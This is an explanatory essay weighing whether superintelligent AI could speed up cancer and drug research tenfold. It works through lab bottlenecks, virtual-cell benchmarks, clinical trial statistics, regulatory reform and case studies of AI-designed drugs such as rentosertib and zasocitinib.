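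Scientists could speed some of this up. Laboratories could copy DNA in Vibrio natriegens, a bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes, instead of E. coli. Biologists might also find a way to copy genes without growing anything. McCarty thinks changes like these could save a day or two per experiment, which would add up across hundreds of thousands of researchers. But they only speed up the preparation, so they would make almost no difference to an experiment that measures how a human tumour responds to a drug over two months.

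Amodei has a more ambitious hope, that AI will invent ways to learn from cells in a dish what scientists can now learn only from live animals. This would save a lot of time if it worked. But new models would face the same difficulty that Scannell found with existing disease models, which are useful only if they rank treatments the way patients' results would. To check this, researchers have to compare a new model with results from animals or people, which take a long time to get. However, they could do much of that comparison once, partly with results they already have, and then use the model thousands of times.

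### Measurements that destroy the sample

Researchers usually have to kill a cell to find out exactly what is in it. Transformer gives the example of a tumour that has stopped responding to a drug. A doctor can take a sample, but it contains only some of the tumour's cells and shows them at a single moment. Nobody can go back and watch how those cells became resistant. Researchers can watch cancer cells evolve in a dish, but a dish leaves out most of what happens in a body.

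Intelligence seems more likely to help with this problem than with slow growth, because no law of nature requires that measuring a cell kill it. Human scientists have already made some progress. McCarty describes Live-seq, which uses a tiny pipette to draw as little as a trillionth of a litre of fluid from a living cell. Researchers can then read the RNA in the fluid to learn which genes are active. Michael Elowitz's group at the California Institute of Technology instead engineered cells to package and export their own RNA.

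Both methods let scientists follow one cell over time, but they would be hard to use on a tumour inside a patient, since one needs a pipette in the cell and the other needs genetically altered cells. Amodei expects AI to invent tools of this kind more quickly, and his optimism seems more plausible here than for experiments that require waiting for animals to age.

### Robots and human hands

A virtual biologist needs robots or people to carry out its experiments. Jacob Kimmel of NewLimit told Transformer that industrial robots are still poor at laboratory biology. A factory robot can repeat the same movements, but laboratory work requires many small decisions based on faint signals, such as how much an electrode resists when it is in the wrong place. Kimmel thinks superintelligence could make robotic laboratories more realistic, but only if hardware also improves, and nobody can yet build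 anything like the human hand.

Some of the difficulty is in noticing unexpected problems. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse, describing a project that kept failing in his laboratory. After six months, his team discovered that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. A robot in the same position would need to notice an oily film that nobody had told it to look for.

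Until such robots exist, the AI can direct people instead, but that doesn't increase the number of people available to do experiments. Suppose scientists spend a third of their time thinking and the rest doing experiments. If AI did all the thinking, they could spend all their time on experiments and do one and a half times as many. To do ten times as many, the world would need more technicians or much better equipment. AI might help supply the technicians by guiding people with little training through each step.

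Experiments also need materials, and according to McCarty, making the DNA for a single human gene costs several hundred dollars. The price per letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to about $0.10, but has not fallen since 2020. At $300 per gene, the DNA for an AI to test a million genes would cost $300 million, not including cells or staff. A large AI company could afford that, but most laboratories could not.

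### Whether simulation could replace experiments

If a computer program could predict what a cell would do, scientists could skip many of these slow and expensive experiments. Biologists call such a program a virtual cell, and McCarty says more than a hundred scientists are working on one.

The most ambitious idea is to simulate a cell from the laws of physics. Chemical reactions happen in billionths of a second, while a human cell takes about a day to divide. A simulation that advanced a billionth of a second at a time would need 86 trillion steps to cover one division, and would have to update every molecule at each step. A superintelligence would have more computing power and could take shortcuts, as meteorologists do in weather models. But biologists have no equivalent of the known equations that describe the atmosphere, so Kelly's point about checking simulations against real cells would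 apply to every shortcut.

Most current models learn from experiments instead. Researchers turn a gene up or down in many cells and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. They train a model on some of these results and then test whether it can predict the rest.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven such models and published the results in the journal Nature Methods. Five of them were foundation models, which had first trained on measurements from millions of cells. For one test, the team used leukaemia cells in which experimenters had turned up 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models saw all the single genes and half the pairs, and had to predict the other half. Their simplest competitor just added up the separate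 effects:

activity with A and B = activity with A + activity with B − normal activity.

All seven models made substantially larger errors than this sum.

Addition can't find interactions, which are cases where the combined effect of two genes differs from the sum of their separate effects. A good model would be most useful in these cases, so the team tested them separately. They found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible ones. None of the models was better at finding them than a rule that always predicts no change from normal.

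The team also tested whether some of the models could predict the effects of changing genes that had not been changed in their training data. None consistently did better than predicting the average result from that data. The best method was a simple linear model trained on the same kind of experiment in a different type of cell. This suggests that the models were limited more by their data than by a lack of sophistication, because training on millions of undisturbed cells helped much less than training on experiments that changed genes. The comparison covered only four datasets, all from cancer cells grown in laboratories. But *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also found that a simple method outperformed the best deep-learning models, and its authors work for Pfizer, a drug company that would benefit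 from better deep-learning models.

Results from 2026 are a little more encouraging. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets. When researchers changed a single gene whose effects were not in the training data, PerturbNet was clearly the best at identifying which other genes would respond. Its lists overlapped with the real ones by 56% on average, while most other methods did badly on several datasets. For pairs of genes, simple addition and linear models still often won when the training data included at least one of the two genes. No method worked consistently on new types of cell, which is a serious weakness for cancer research because each tumour is in some ways a new type of cell.

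Part of the difficulty is that the usual way of scoring these models makes them look excellent. In the preprint *The Delta Gap*, Gao (2026) tested a widely used model called GEARS on 509 gene changes it hadn't seen. Its predictions of overall gene activity had a correlation of 0.977 with the real results, where 1 is perfect. But changing one gene leaves most others alone, so a model can score this high by describing an unaltered cell. When Gao scored only the predicted changes, the correlation fell to 0.076, while predicting the same average change every time scored 0.267. Gao then retrained the model to focus on changes and corrected its answers with results from similar genes. This raised its score to about 0.22, still lower than predicting the average change.

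*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, is less pessimistic. It cites recent comparisons in which foundation models do better on some measures, and concludes that "the jury is still out". A public competition has also produced mixed results. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* (2025). One entrant, the company Turbine, says in *How did we get a regression model to the top* that, given relevant data, some predictions were nearly as accurate as repeating the experiment, but that the challenge was too easy. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) sets a harder task. The organisers provide no training data, and models must predict the effects of turning down genes in six cell types whose responses to such changes they were not trained on.

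So simulation can't replace experiments yet, even for single cells in a dish, and whole bodies are much harder to simulate. This is evidence about specialised models, and a superintelligence might build better ones. But simply making the models bigger doesn't seem to be enough, because larger and more complex ones don't consistently predict better in new settings, according to *Virtual cells*, another review. Stańczak and Niazi (2026), in *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells*, ask whether it would help to build known biochemical rules into the models. McCarty thinks scientists will first need much better experimental data, which would mean doing more experiments before simulation can replace them.

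A model can still save time without replacing experiments. If its predictions are right somewhat more often than a scientist's intuition, she can use them to decide which experiments to skip.

### A project of ten experiments

To see how much time this might save, imagine a project that needs ten experiments, each of which depends on the result of the last. Before each one, the team spends four weeks analysing results and planning. The experiment itself then takes eight weeks. The total time is

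number of experiments × (thinking time + bench time) = 10 × (4 + 8) = 120 weeks.

Now suppose AI makes the thinking instant. It might also choose experiments so well that the project needs only five of them.

| Case | Experiments | Weeks for each | Total weeks | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 10 | 4 + 8 | 120 | – |
| Instant thinking | 10 | 0 + 8 | 80 | 1.5 times |
| Instant thinking and half the experiments | 5 | 0 + 8 | 40 | 3 times |

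Suppose a project takes ten experiments, run one after another, each with four weeks of thinking and eight weeks at the bench. If AI made the thinking instant, the project would take a third less time. Choosing better experiments would save more, because each experiment the team avoids also saves eight weeks at the bench. But even with instant thinking and only five experiments, the project would be just three times as fast. To finish ten times as fast, the team would have to complete each of the five experiments in less than two and a half weeks.

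The result depends heavily on how long each experiment takes. If each one takes 26 weeks, as it might with mice, the human team needs 300 weeks. Instant thinking cuts this to 260 weeks, and also halving the number of experiments cuts it to 130, which is 2.3 times as fast as the human team. With CRISPR, however, Amodei thinks the missing step was an idea, and a faster thinker might have saved years.

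An AI with plenty of money could also run experiments before it knew whether it needed them. Suppose each experiment has two possible results, and each result calls for a different next experiment. The AI could run the first experiment and both possible second ones at the same time, then ignore the one that turned out irrelevant. Covering all five steps at once would take 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 experiments, about three times as many as the human team ran, so it would need more labor and materials. But the project would finish in eight weeks, 15 times as fast as the human team. This approach fails if a later experiment needs cells or animals that an earlier one produces, or if a result is one nobody anticipated.

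These are speed-ups for one project, while Amodei's tenfold estimate is for all of biology. The field could make discoveries ten times as fast even if each project ran only three times as fast, as long as more than three times as many projects ran at once and succeeded as often. He thinks most major discoveries don't depend on each other, which would make this possible. But a patient whose cure depends on one chain of experiments would see only the threefold speed-up, and would then have to wait for the trials.

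## Clinical trials, approval and delivery

For a typical drug, trials take longer than all the laboratory work before them. ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024), a report from a technology think tank, estimates that discovery and animal testing together take five to six years, and trials in people take 9.1 years on average. Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a trade publication, reports that clinical development took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, based on figures from the research institute of IQVIA, a company that runs trials.

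Biology accounts for only part of that time. The median trial took more than 16 months just to enrol its patients in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026). The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that the gaps between trials also grew by three months. Companies use these gaps to analyse results, raise money and get permission for the next trial, and AI could help with much of that.

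### Stage lengths, costs and success rates

The stage lengths and cancer success rates in the table below cover 2011 to 2020 and come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021), by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group. The success rates for all drugs cover 2014 to 2023 and come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* The costs are averages per drug entering each stage, in 2013 dollars, and come from *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, by DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016).

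| Stage | Length | Cost per drug tested | All drugs that pass | Cancer drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | $25 million | 47% | 49% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | $59 million | 28% | 25% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | $255 million | 55% | 48% |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | – | 92% | 92% |
| Whole path | 10.5 years | – | 6.7% | 5.3% |

The overall rate is the product of the rates for the four stages. For all drugs, that is 0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 = 0.067, or about one drug in 15.

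Estimates of the clinical success rate for cancer drugs vary. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* gives 4.7%, while *Estimating clinical trial success rates and related parameters in oncology* gives 3.3% for 24,448 development programmes between 2005 and 2018. Part of the difference probably comes from what researchers count. A drug that works against one cancer and fails against four others is one success in five if they count programmes, but one in one if they count drugs. *A cross-sectional study on the first-in-human trials of anticancer drugs* found that 10.3% of 261 cancer drug trials in the United States had led to an approval. Most of the other drugs were still in development or had an unknown status, so the final share could be higher.

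Total costs are even less certain. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* cites an average of $704 million per new drug, with estimates from $318 million to $2.8 billion. For cancer, *Research and Development Spending to Bring a Single Cancer Drug to Market* (Prasad and Mailankody, 2017) found a median of $648 million across ten drugs. It covered companies getting their first drug approved, which leaves out many that spent the money and failed.

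### What instant discovery would do

Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the time that this part takes and s is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose discovery and animal testing take 5.5 years, and trials and approval take ten. Then p is 5.5/15.5, or 0.355. If AI made the first part ten times as fast, the total speed-up would be 1 / (0.645 + 0.0355), or about 1.5.

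| Discovery and animal testing | Trials and approval | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 years | 10 years | 15.5 years | – |
| 0.55 years | 10 years | 10.55 years | 1.47 times |
| Instant | 10 years | 10 years | 1.55 times |
| Instant | 5 years | 5 years | 3.1 times |
| Instant | 1 year | 1 year | 15.5 times |

Even a perfect drug designer would therefore save only about a third of the time, unless trials changed too.

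The result depends on how much research remains, though. For many cancers, nobody knows what a drug should target. If human researchers would need another 20 years of basic science to find out, the whole process would take 35.5 years, and instant discovery would make it about 3.5 times as fast. So superintelligence would save the most time on the diseases people understand least, and no discovery time on a drug already in phase 3.

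Failed treatments also add time. Amodei expects researchers to need "a few tries" in patients before they get a treatment right, with each drug taking about a year from end to end. Three tries in a row would then take three years, well within his forecast of five to ten years. If each try took ten years, they would take 30. An AI could test many drugs in parallel, but drugs already in trials couldn't benefit from what it learned from the first failure. His forecast for medicine therefore depends on much shorter trials as well as better laboratories.

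### More successes without faster ones

How long one drug takes is a separate matter from how many drugs succeed each year, because thousands of drugs can be in trials at the same time. If the flow is steady,

successes per year = drugs entering trials per year × share that succeed.

If 1,000 drugs enter trials each year and 6.7% succeed, 67 succeed each year. That is roughly the real scale, since the IQVIA Institute counted 79 new drugs launched worldwide in 2025. If AI doubled the success rate, the number would rise to 134, but each drug would still take ten years. The extra drugs would greatly help someone who gets cancer in 2045, but they would arrive too late for someone who has three years to live now.

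Most of the gain in success rates would have to come from phase 2, where most drugs fail. IQVIA (2026) reports a phase 1 success rate of 75% for AI-enabled programmes at young companies. If every drug did that well in phase 1 and nothing else changed, the overall success rate would rise from 6.7% to only 10.6%. A safe molecule may still act on the wrong target, and *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes from a small sample that AI has not yet made it easier to choose the right one.

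Doubling the phase 2 success rate would double the overall success rate. But with the costs in the table, trial spending per approved drug would fall only from about $1.3 billion to $0.9 billion, because twice as many drugs would go on to the expensive phase 3. An industry with a fixed budget could then afford about 44% more approvals.

### Whether very good drugs get through faster

Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to tell whether it is worth taking. He argues that trials go much faster when a treatment works very well.

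Statisticians can check part of this with a formula for trials that compare survival in two equal groups:

events needed = 4(z_α/2 + z_β)² / (ln HR)².

If survival is the endpoint, an event is a death. HR is the hazard ratio, so 0.8 means that treated patients die at 80% of the rate of the comparison group. The two z values depend on how sure the researchers want to be. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if the drug does nothing, so z_α/2 is 1.96. They also want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, so z_β is 0.84. The top of the fraction is then about 31.4.

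| Hazard ratio | (ln HR)² | Deaths needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.050 | 631 |
| 0.5 | 0.480 | 65 |
| 0.3 | 1.450 | 22 |

A trial needs about 29 times as many deaths to show that a drug cuts the death rate by 20% as to show that a drug cuts it by 70%. This strongly supports Amodei on the size of trials.

But researchers still have to wait for those deaths. Suppose 400 patients join a trial on the same day, split evenly between two groups, and the drug halves the death rate. If half of the comparison group would die within a year, the trial reaches 65 deaths after about four months. If only 2% of the comparison group would die each year, it takes about 12 years. Enrolling 4,000 patients would cut that to about 13 months, but researchers would have to find ten times as many patients and would learn nothing about what happens in year ten. The formula assumes that the hazard ratio stays constant,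 so it can be misleading when a treatment takes months to start working.

Safety sets another minimum. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people. They could accept less certainty for a drug that could save dying patients, but hardly for one that healthy people would take for years to prevent cancer.

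The history of CAR-T therapy is a good test of Amodei's claim because the therapy works extremely well against some leukaemias. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first version in 2017 after a trial with no comparison group, in which 83% of 63 patients went into remission within three months. The trial was tiny by the usual standards, as Amodei would predict. But approval still came five years after the first child received the treatment, in 2012.

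### Teslo's reply

Amodei went further in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, speculating that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo replies that Amodei has confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. No matter how good the drug is, researchers still have to recruit patients, ship samples, satisfy regulators and wait for the outcome.

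Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of millions of people. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, and 83.7% of phase 3 trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development. Fractures are fairly rare and unpredictable, so to show that a drug prevents them, companies have to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

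The example doesn't quite refute Amodei, because a drug can be likely to work without having a large effect. If a new osteoporosis drug prevented nearly all fractures, the formula implies that its trial could be far smaller. Teslo's division into success rate and speed leaves out effect size, although she mentions in a footnote that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming. Her argument is stronger for outcomes that take years to appear, because a larger effect wouldn't make them appear sooner.

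Some breast cancers come back more than ten years after treatment, so researchers can't know within a year that a drug has cured a patient. A regulator can still approve the drug because it keeps more people alive for two years, and doctors can use it for a decade before anyone is sure that it is a cure. Superintelligence can't tell those patients in the first year that they are safe unless it finds a measurement that reliably predicts whether the cancer will return.

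### Surrogate endpoints and accelerated approval

Researchers in cancer trials often record whether tumours shrink, or how long they take to start growing again, instead of waiting for deaths. These measurements are called surrogate endpoints.

Surrogates affect both how long trials take and which diseases companies work on. According to 2015 research cited by Teslo, the FDA accepted short-term surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The same research estimated that getting a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7% to 23%. Shorter trials could therefore also increase the number of successes per year.

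Since 1992 the FDA has offered accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases when a surrogate is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company can sell the drug at once but has to run further trials to confirm the benefit. Imatinib, a pill for chronic myeloid leukaemia, got accelerated approval in 2001 because most patients' blood counts returned to normal, and later trials confirmed that it worked very well. Bevacizumab got accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed tumour growth. Later trials found a smaller delay and no increase in survival, and the FDA revoked that approval in 2011.

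*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017. By the time of the analysis, 63% had moved to regular approval, 22% had been withdrawn, and 15% were still pending. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 43%. The FDA had moved some of the others to regular approval based on another surrogate measure.

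This record is hard to judge without knowing how much the effective drugs helped the people who got them early. A system with no withdrawals would probably be too cautious. But the record does show that tumour measurements often fail to establish whether patients live longer or better. Most of these drugs had modest effects, and a surrogate should be easier to trust when nearly every patient's tumours disappear and do not return.

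AI could search blood tests, scans and genetic data for signals that people have missed and that might serve as better surrogates. But to trust a signal, researchers need trials that measured both the signal and survival, so they can check that treatments that improve one also improve the other. Transformer calls this circular, because AI would need data from slow trials to validate the markers meant to speed trials up.

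Thousands of finished trials already contain some of the data needed to validate surrogate markers, and once researchers have validated a marker, every company can use it. But no single company has much reason to pay for something its competitors will get free. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get regulators to accept bone density as a surrogate for fractures. She argues that the science was good enough, but the data was spread across many companies, funding was weak, and the approval process was long and opaque. Existing markers may also not work for the new types of treatment that people hope superintelligence will invent. A marker that predicts survival on chemotherapy may not predict it on a drug that works in a completely different way.

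### Why the COVID-19 vaccines were fast

The COVID-19 vaccines are the usual proof that trials can go much faster. Amodei notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months and argues that about two would have been enough. (In the United States, the first decision was an emergency authorisation, and full approval came later.)

Scientists had already spent years on mRNA and on related coronaviruses, so they could design a COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome. Governments promised to buy doses or paid for development before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. This let companies build up manufacturing during the trials and start each phase before the previous one had finished. Regulators reviewed data as it arrived.

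Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people in their main vaccine trial, and the spread of the virus produced 170 cases of COVID-19 within months, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. These events correspond to a hazard ratio of about 0.05, for which the formula gives only four. The researchers collected many more because they wanted a precise estimate, and the FDA wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose.

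Two months for the whole process seems too optimistic for a trial like this one. The doses were three weeks apart, so researchers would have had only a few weeks to monitor fully vaccinated people. They could have gone faster by deliberately infecting volunteers or accepting much less safety data, but even with a better vaccine, someone would have had to decide whether to take those risks.

Cancer researchers could copy the early funding and overlapping phases of the COVID-19 vaccine trials. A higher success rate might also shorten trials indirectly, because starting phase 3 before phase 2 ends wastes a lot of money when 72% of drugs fail phase 2, but makes sense when nearly all of them pass. Cancer prevention trials would still take longer, since COVID-19 infected people within weeks, while a cancer vaccine for healthy people might take a decade to prevent enough tumours for a trial to detect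 the effect.

### Amodei's reforms and Teslo's

In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says the usual regulatory path takes seven to eight years. He blames this partly on an assumption that most drugs don't work or aren't safe, and expects AI to overload the system with drugs that work and are safe. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI in place of some experiments. AI might predict how a drug moves through the body, which dose to use, or whether the drug is toxic, which could replace tests in several animal species. He also suggests synthetic control arms, in which researchers compare treated patients with data from earlier patients instead of recruiting a full comparison group. For drugs that work very well, he wants more flexible forms of accelerated approval.

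Teslo would start by running more early trials in people, because AI for drug development learns mostly from cell and animal data. In the United States, both an ethics board and the FDA review a typical phase 1 trial before it starts. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and someone notifies the regulator, who can still inspect or stop them. Industry leaders told her informally that Australian sites can start dosing patients about twice as fast. That is weak evidence, and a quicker start doesn't shorten the later trials. Saving six months would shorten a ten-year path by only 5%. The larger benefit would be the human data, which might help AI choose better drugs for phase 2.

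These reforms are mostly compatible, and Amodei and Teslo both want better surrogates, but they differ on what has to come first. If today's AI can't predict human results well enough, regulators will have little to accept under Amodei's plan until the kind of trials Teslo wants have produced more data. Amodei could reply that he asks for standards now so that agencies can adopt the methods as soon as they work.

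Synthetic control arms, which compare treated patients with earlier ones, show why those standards matter. The earlier patients may have been sicker or had worse care, which would make a useless drug look good. This error matters less when almost everyone with the disease used to die and most treated patients now survive. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, argues that anyone using a model to support an approval should check it against real patients' outcomes rather than against other models. It also says reviewers should see the model's training data and known failures.

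People disagree about whether technology or policy can do more to lower the cost of clinical trials. Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* describes Teslo's argument that the cost of trials, rather than of discovery, is the main reason drug development has become less productive, and that policy is probably the best way to lower that cost. The article also describes companies, such as Formation Bio, that are trying to make trials cheaper with technology.

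AI developers don't fully control either route. The FDA had been adopting AI quickly, including a language model called Elsa that helps staff write and summarise reports. But its commissioner, Marty Makary, and its chief AI officer have both left, and Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that it is unclear who now leads the effort. The acting commissioner says AI is still a top priority.

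### Getting treatments to patients

Even after a treatment is approved, its price and the difficulty of making it can keep it from patients. The first CAR-T therapy went on sale in the United States at $475,000 for a single treatment, before hospital costs. The price is high partly because technicians have to make each treatment from the patient's own cells, so a factory can't produce one large batch for many patients as it can with pills. AI might help by inventing a version made from a donor's cells or inside the patient's body, but that version would need its own trials.

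Amodei is optimistic about delivery because he thinks people generally use new drugs once they exist, whereas they resist some other technologies that work well. This seems broadly right for rich countries, but cervical cancer is a counterexample worldwide. Doctors have been able to find and treat its early stages for decades, and a vaccine against the virus that causes nearly all cases has existed since 2006. About 350,000 women still died of it in 2022, more than 90% of them in low- and middle-income countries. Most were too old to have had the vaccine as girls, but screening could have saved many of them.

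Patients can also miss out on a timely diagnosis in countries with plenty of scanners and specialists. Thomas (2024), in *“AI will cure cancer” misunderstands both AI and medicine*, describes the case of Ilene Ruhoy, a neurologist whose colleagues put her symptoms down to stress and anxiety. By the time she got a brain scan, she had a tumour seven centimetres across, too large for surgeons to remove completely. It has since grown back. Thomas cites British research in which almost one in three patients with brain tumours saw a doctor at least five times before getting the right diagnosis.

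Thomas argues that an AI that reads scans perfectly can't help a patient whose doctor never orders one. If Ruhoy could have consulted an AI directly, it might have told her to insist on a scan much sooner, but she would still have needed someone to agree to do it.

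## What AI has delivered in medicine so far

### AlphaFold and why it worked

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the clearest success of AI in biology. Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids, and the shape each chain folds into determines what it can stick to. Measuring these shapes in a laboratory is slow. According to Transformer, a doctoral student can spend much of her twenties isolating a handful of proteins for long enough to photograph them.

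AlphaFold starts with a protein's amino acid sequence and searches databases for similar proteins in other species. It looks for pairs of positions that tend to change together, because amino acids that evolve together probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, uses these clues to estimate how close each part of the chain is to every other part. It then produces a three-dimensional shape and a score for how reliable each part is. DeepMind trained the system on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where biologists had deposited about 170,000 measured structures over 50 years.

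The predictions were also easy to check, because every two years the organisers of a competition called CASP give teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and scores above about 90 are roughly as good as a laboratory measurement. In 2021 DeepMind released predicted shapes for nearly every human protein. Only 58% of the amino acids in them had good reliability scores, partly because some stretches of protein have no fixed shape.

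Transformer argues that cancer research lacks all the conditions that made this possible. It has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank. A treatment might be a pill, an antibody or a living cell, so nobody can tell an AI exactly what to produce. And to check whether a treatment works, researchers have to give it to patients and wait. This is true of cancer as a whole, but some smaller problems look more like protein folding. For example, hospitals have millions of mammograms, and later records show which women had cancer. AI will probably do best on problems like that.

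### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the best test so far of AI in early drug discovery, because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the drug's target and to design the molecule. The disease gradually scars the lungs, and existing drugs slow it but don't reverse it.

According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), one program ranked possible targets and another generated molecules to act on the chosen one. The target was a protein called TNIK. The trial's lead investigator, quoted in a later announcement (Insilico Medicine, 2026), says nobody had linked it to fibrosis before. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the team took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for the last round of animal tests.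 The team then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the first trial in patients, a phase 2a study of 71 people in China. Researchers randomly assigned patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, while all of them kept taking their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, but researchers also measured how much air patients could blow out after a full breath. AJMC, a medical news publication, reports that this rose by 98.4 ml on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 ml on placebo. People with untreated IPF typically lose around 200 ml a year, so a difference of 119 ml in 12 weeks would be impressive if it is real.

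It may not be real, though. The 95% confidence intervals were 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the highest dose and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo. Dividing the width of each interval by 3.92 gives standard errors of about 45 and 49 ml, so the interval for the difference is roughly

118.7 ± 1.96 × √(45² + 49²) = −12 to 249 ml.

The result is therefore compatible with a large benefit or with none. Each group had only about 18 patients, and the 98.4 ml figure comes from the best of three schedules, which makes a lucky result more likely. Quality-of-life data were mostly inconclusive, although patients on the highest dose reported less trouble with coughing.

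A phase 3 trial that began in September 2026 will compare rentosertib with a placebo in about 320 patients over one year. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists the trial registry's estimate of October 2029 for the main results. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years from the start of phase 3 if all goes well, at least twice the 18 months in which AI found the target and the molecule.

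### Zasocitinib and the disputed label

Zasocitinib is closer to approval. It is a daily pill for plaque psoriasis, a disease in which the immune system causes scaly patches of skin. It blocks a protein called TYK2. The company Nimbus discovered the drug and sold it to Takeda for $4 billion.

Takeda ran two phase 3 trials in 21 countries, with 693 and 1,108 participants. After 16 weeks:

| Share of patients | Zasocitinib | Placebo | Apremilast, an older pill |
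|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin, first trial | 71% | 11% | 32% |
| Clear or almost clear skin, second trial | 69% | 13% | 30% |
| Complete clearance, first trial | 33% | 0.7% | 3% |
| Complete clearance, second trial | 25% | 1% | 4% |

These effects are large and consistent across trials, so there is little doubt that the drug works. Takeda later compared it directly with Sotyktu, a pill that blocks the same protein. Over 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, more than 2.5 times the share on Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. The FDA expects to decide in the first quarter of 2027 whether to approve zasocitinib.

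It is less clear how much credit AI deserves. Nimbus used physics-based simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and found zasocitinib in 2020. The drug's target was already well known. Peter Tummino, the company's head of research, has said he wouldn't call zasocitinib the first AI-approved drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The drug is good evidence that computers can help chemists improve on an existing type of drug, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can find out what causes a disease.

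The same is true of GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that is also in phase 3. Its developer, Generate Biomedicines, says it used AI to make the antibody bind more tightly and last longer, so that patients need an injection only every six months. The trial registry lists late 2028 or early 2029 as the estimated date for the main results.

### China's approval of Mprosevir

As of mid-November 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval, but China had conditionally approved Mprosevir that year for adults with mild to moderate COVID-19. Researchers at Westlake University and its partners developed the drug with help from AI, according to the Argentine news channel Canal 26.

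The researchers began with a library of about 49 billion compounds, each carrying a DNA tag. They could expose the whole library to a protein at once, wash away whatever didn't stick and identify the rest by their tags. This left more than 100 promising molecules. AI then cut the list to nine within days, and six proved highly active. Chemists spent another two years improving the one they chose.

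So a laboratory technique did most of the narrowing, from billions of molecules to about a hundred. AI did the next step well, but laboratories often test far more than 100 molecules without AI. Canal 26 stresses that the team took only three and a half years to get from the initial molecule to the end of clinical trials. That is fast, perhaps partly because most people with mild COVID-19 recover within days or weeks, so researchers quickly learn whether a drug helps. A cancer drug developed with the same help from AI would take much longer to test.

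### Programmes that companies dropped

Many of the early AI drugs have failed. DSP-1181, which Exscientia designed with AI for obsessive-compulsive disorder, didn't get past phase 1. BenevolentAI's treatment for eczema failed in phase 2a, and the company left the Amsterdam stock exchange in March 2025 after a major restructuring. Verge Genomics used AI to develop a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but it got no further than an early trial, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

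Recursion has collected its own data on a huge scale by photographing cells after changing their genes or adding drugs, and it uses AI to find drugs that make diseased cells look healthy again. This led it to REC-994, an old compound that it tested against a disease of the brain's blood vessels. Early scans looked encouraging, but longer follow-up didn't confirm the improvement, and Recursion stopped the programme in 2025. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the decision to shelve several drugs was "data-driven" and a planned result of the company's merger with Exscientia.

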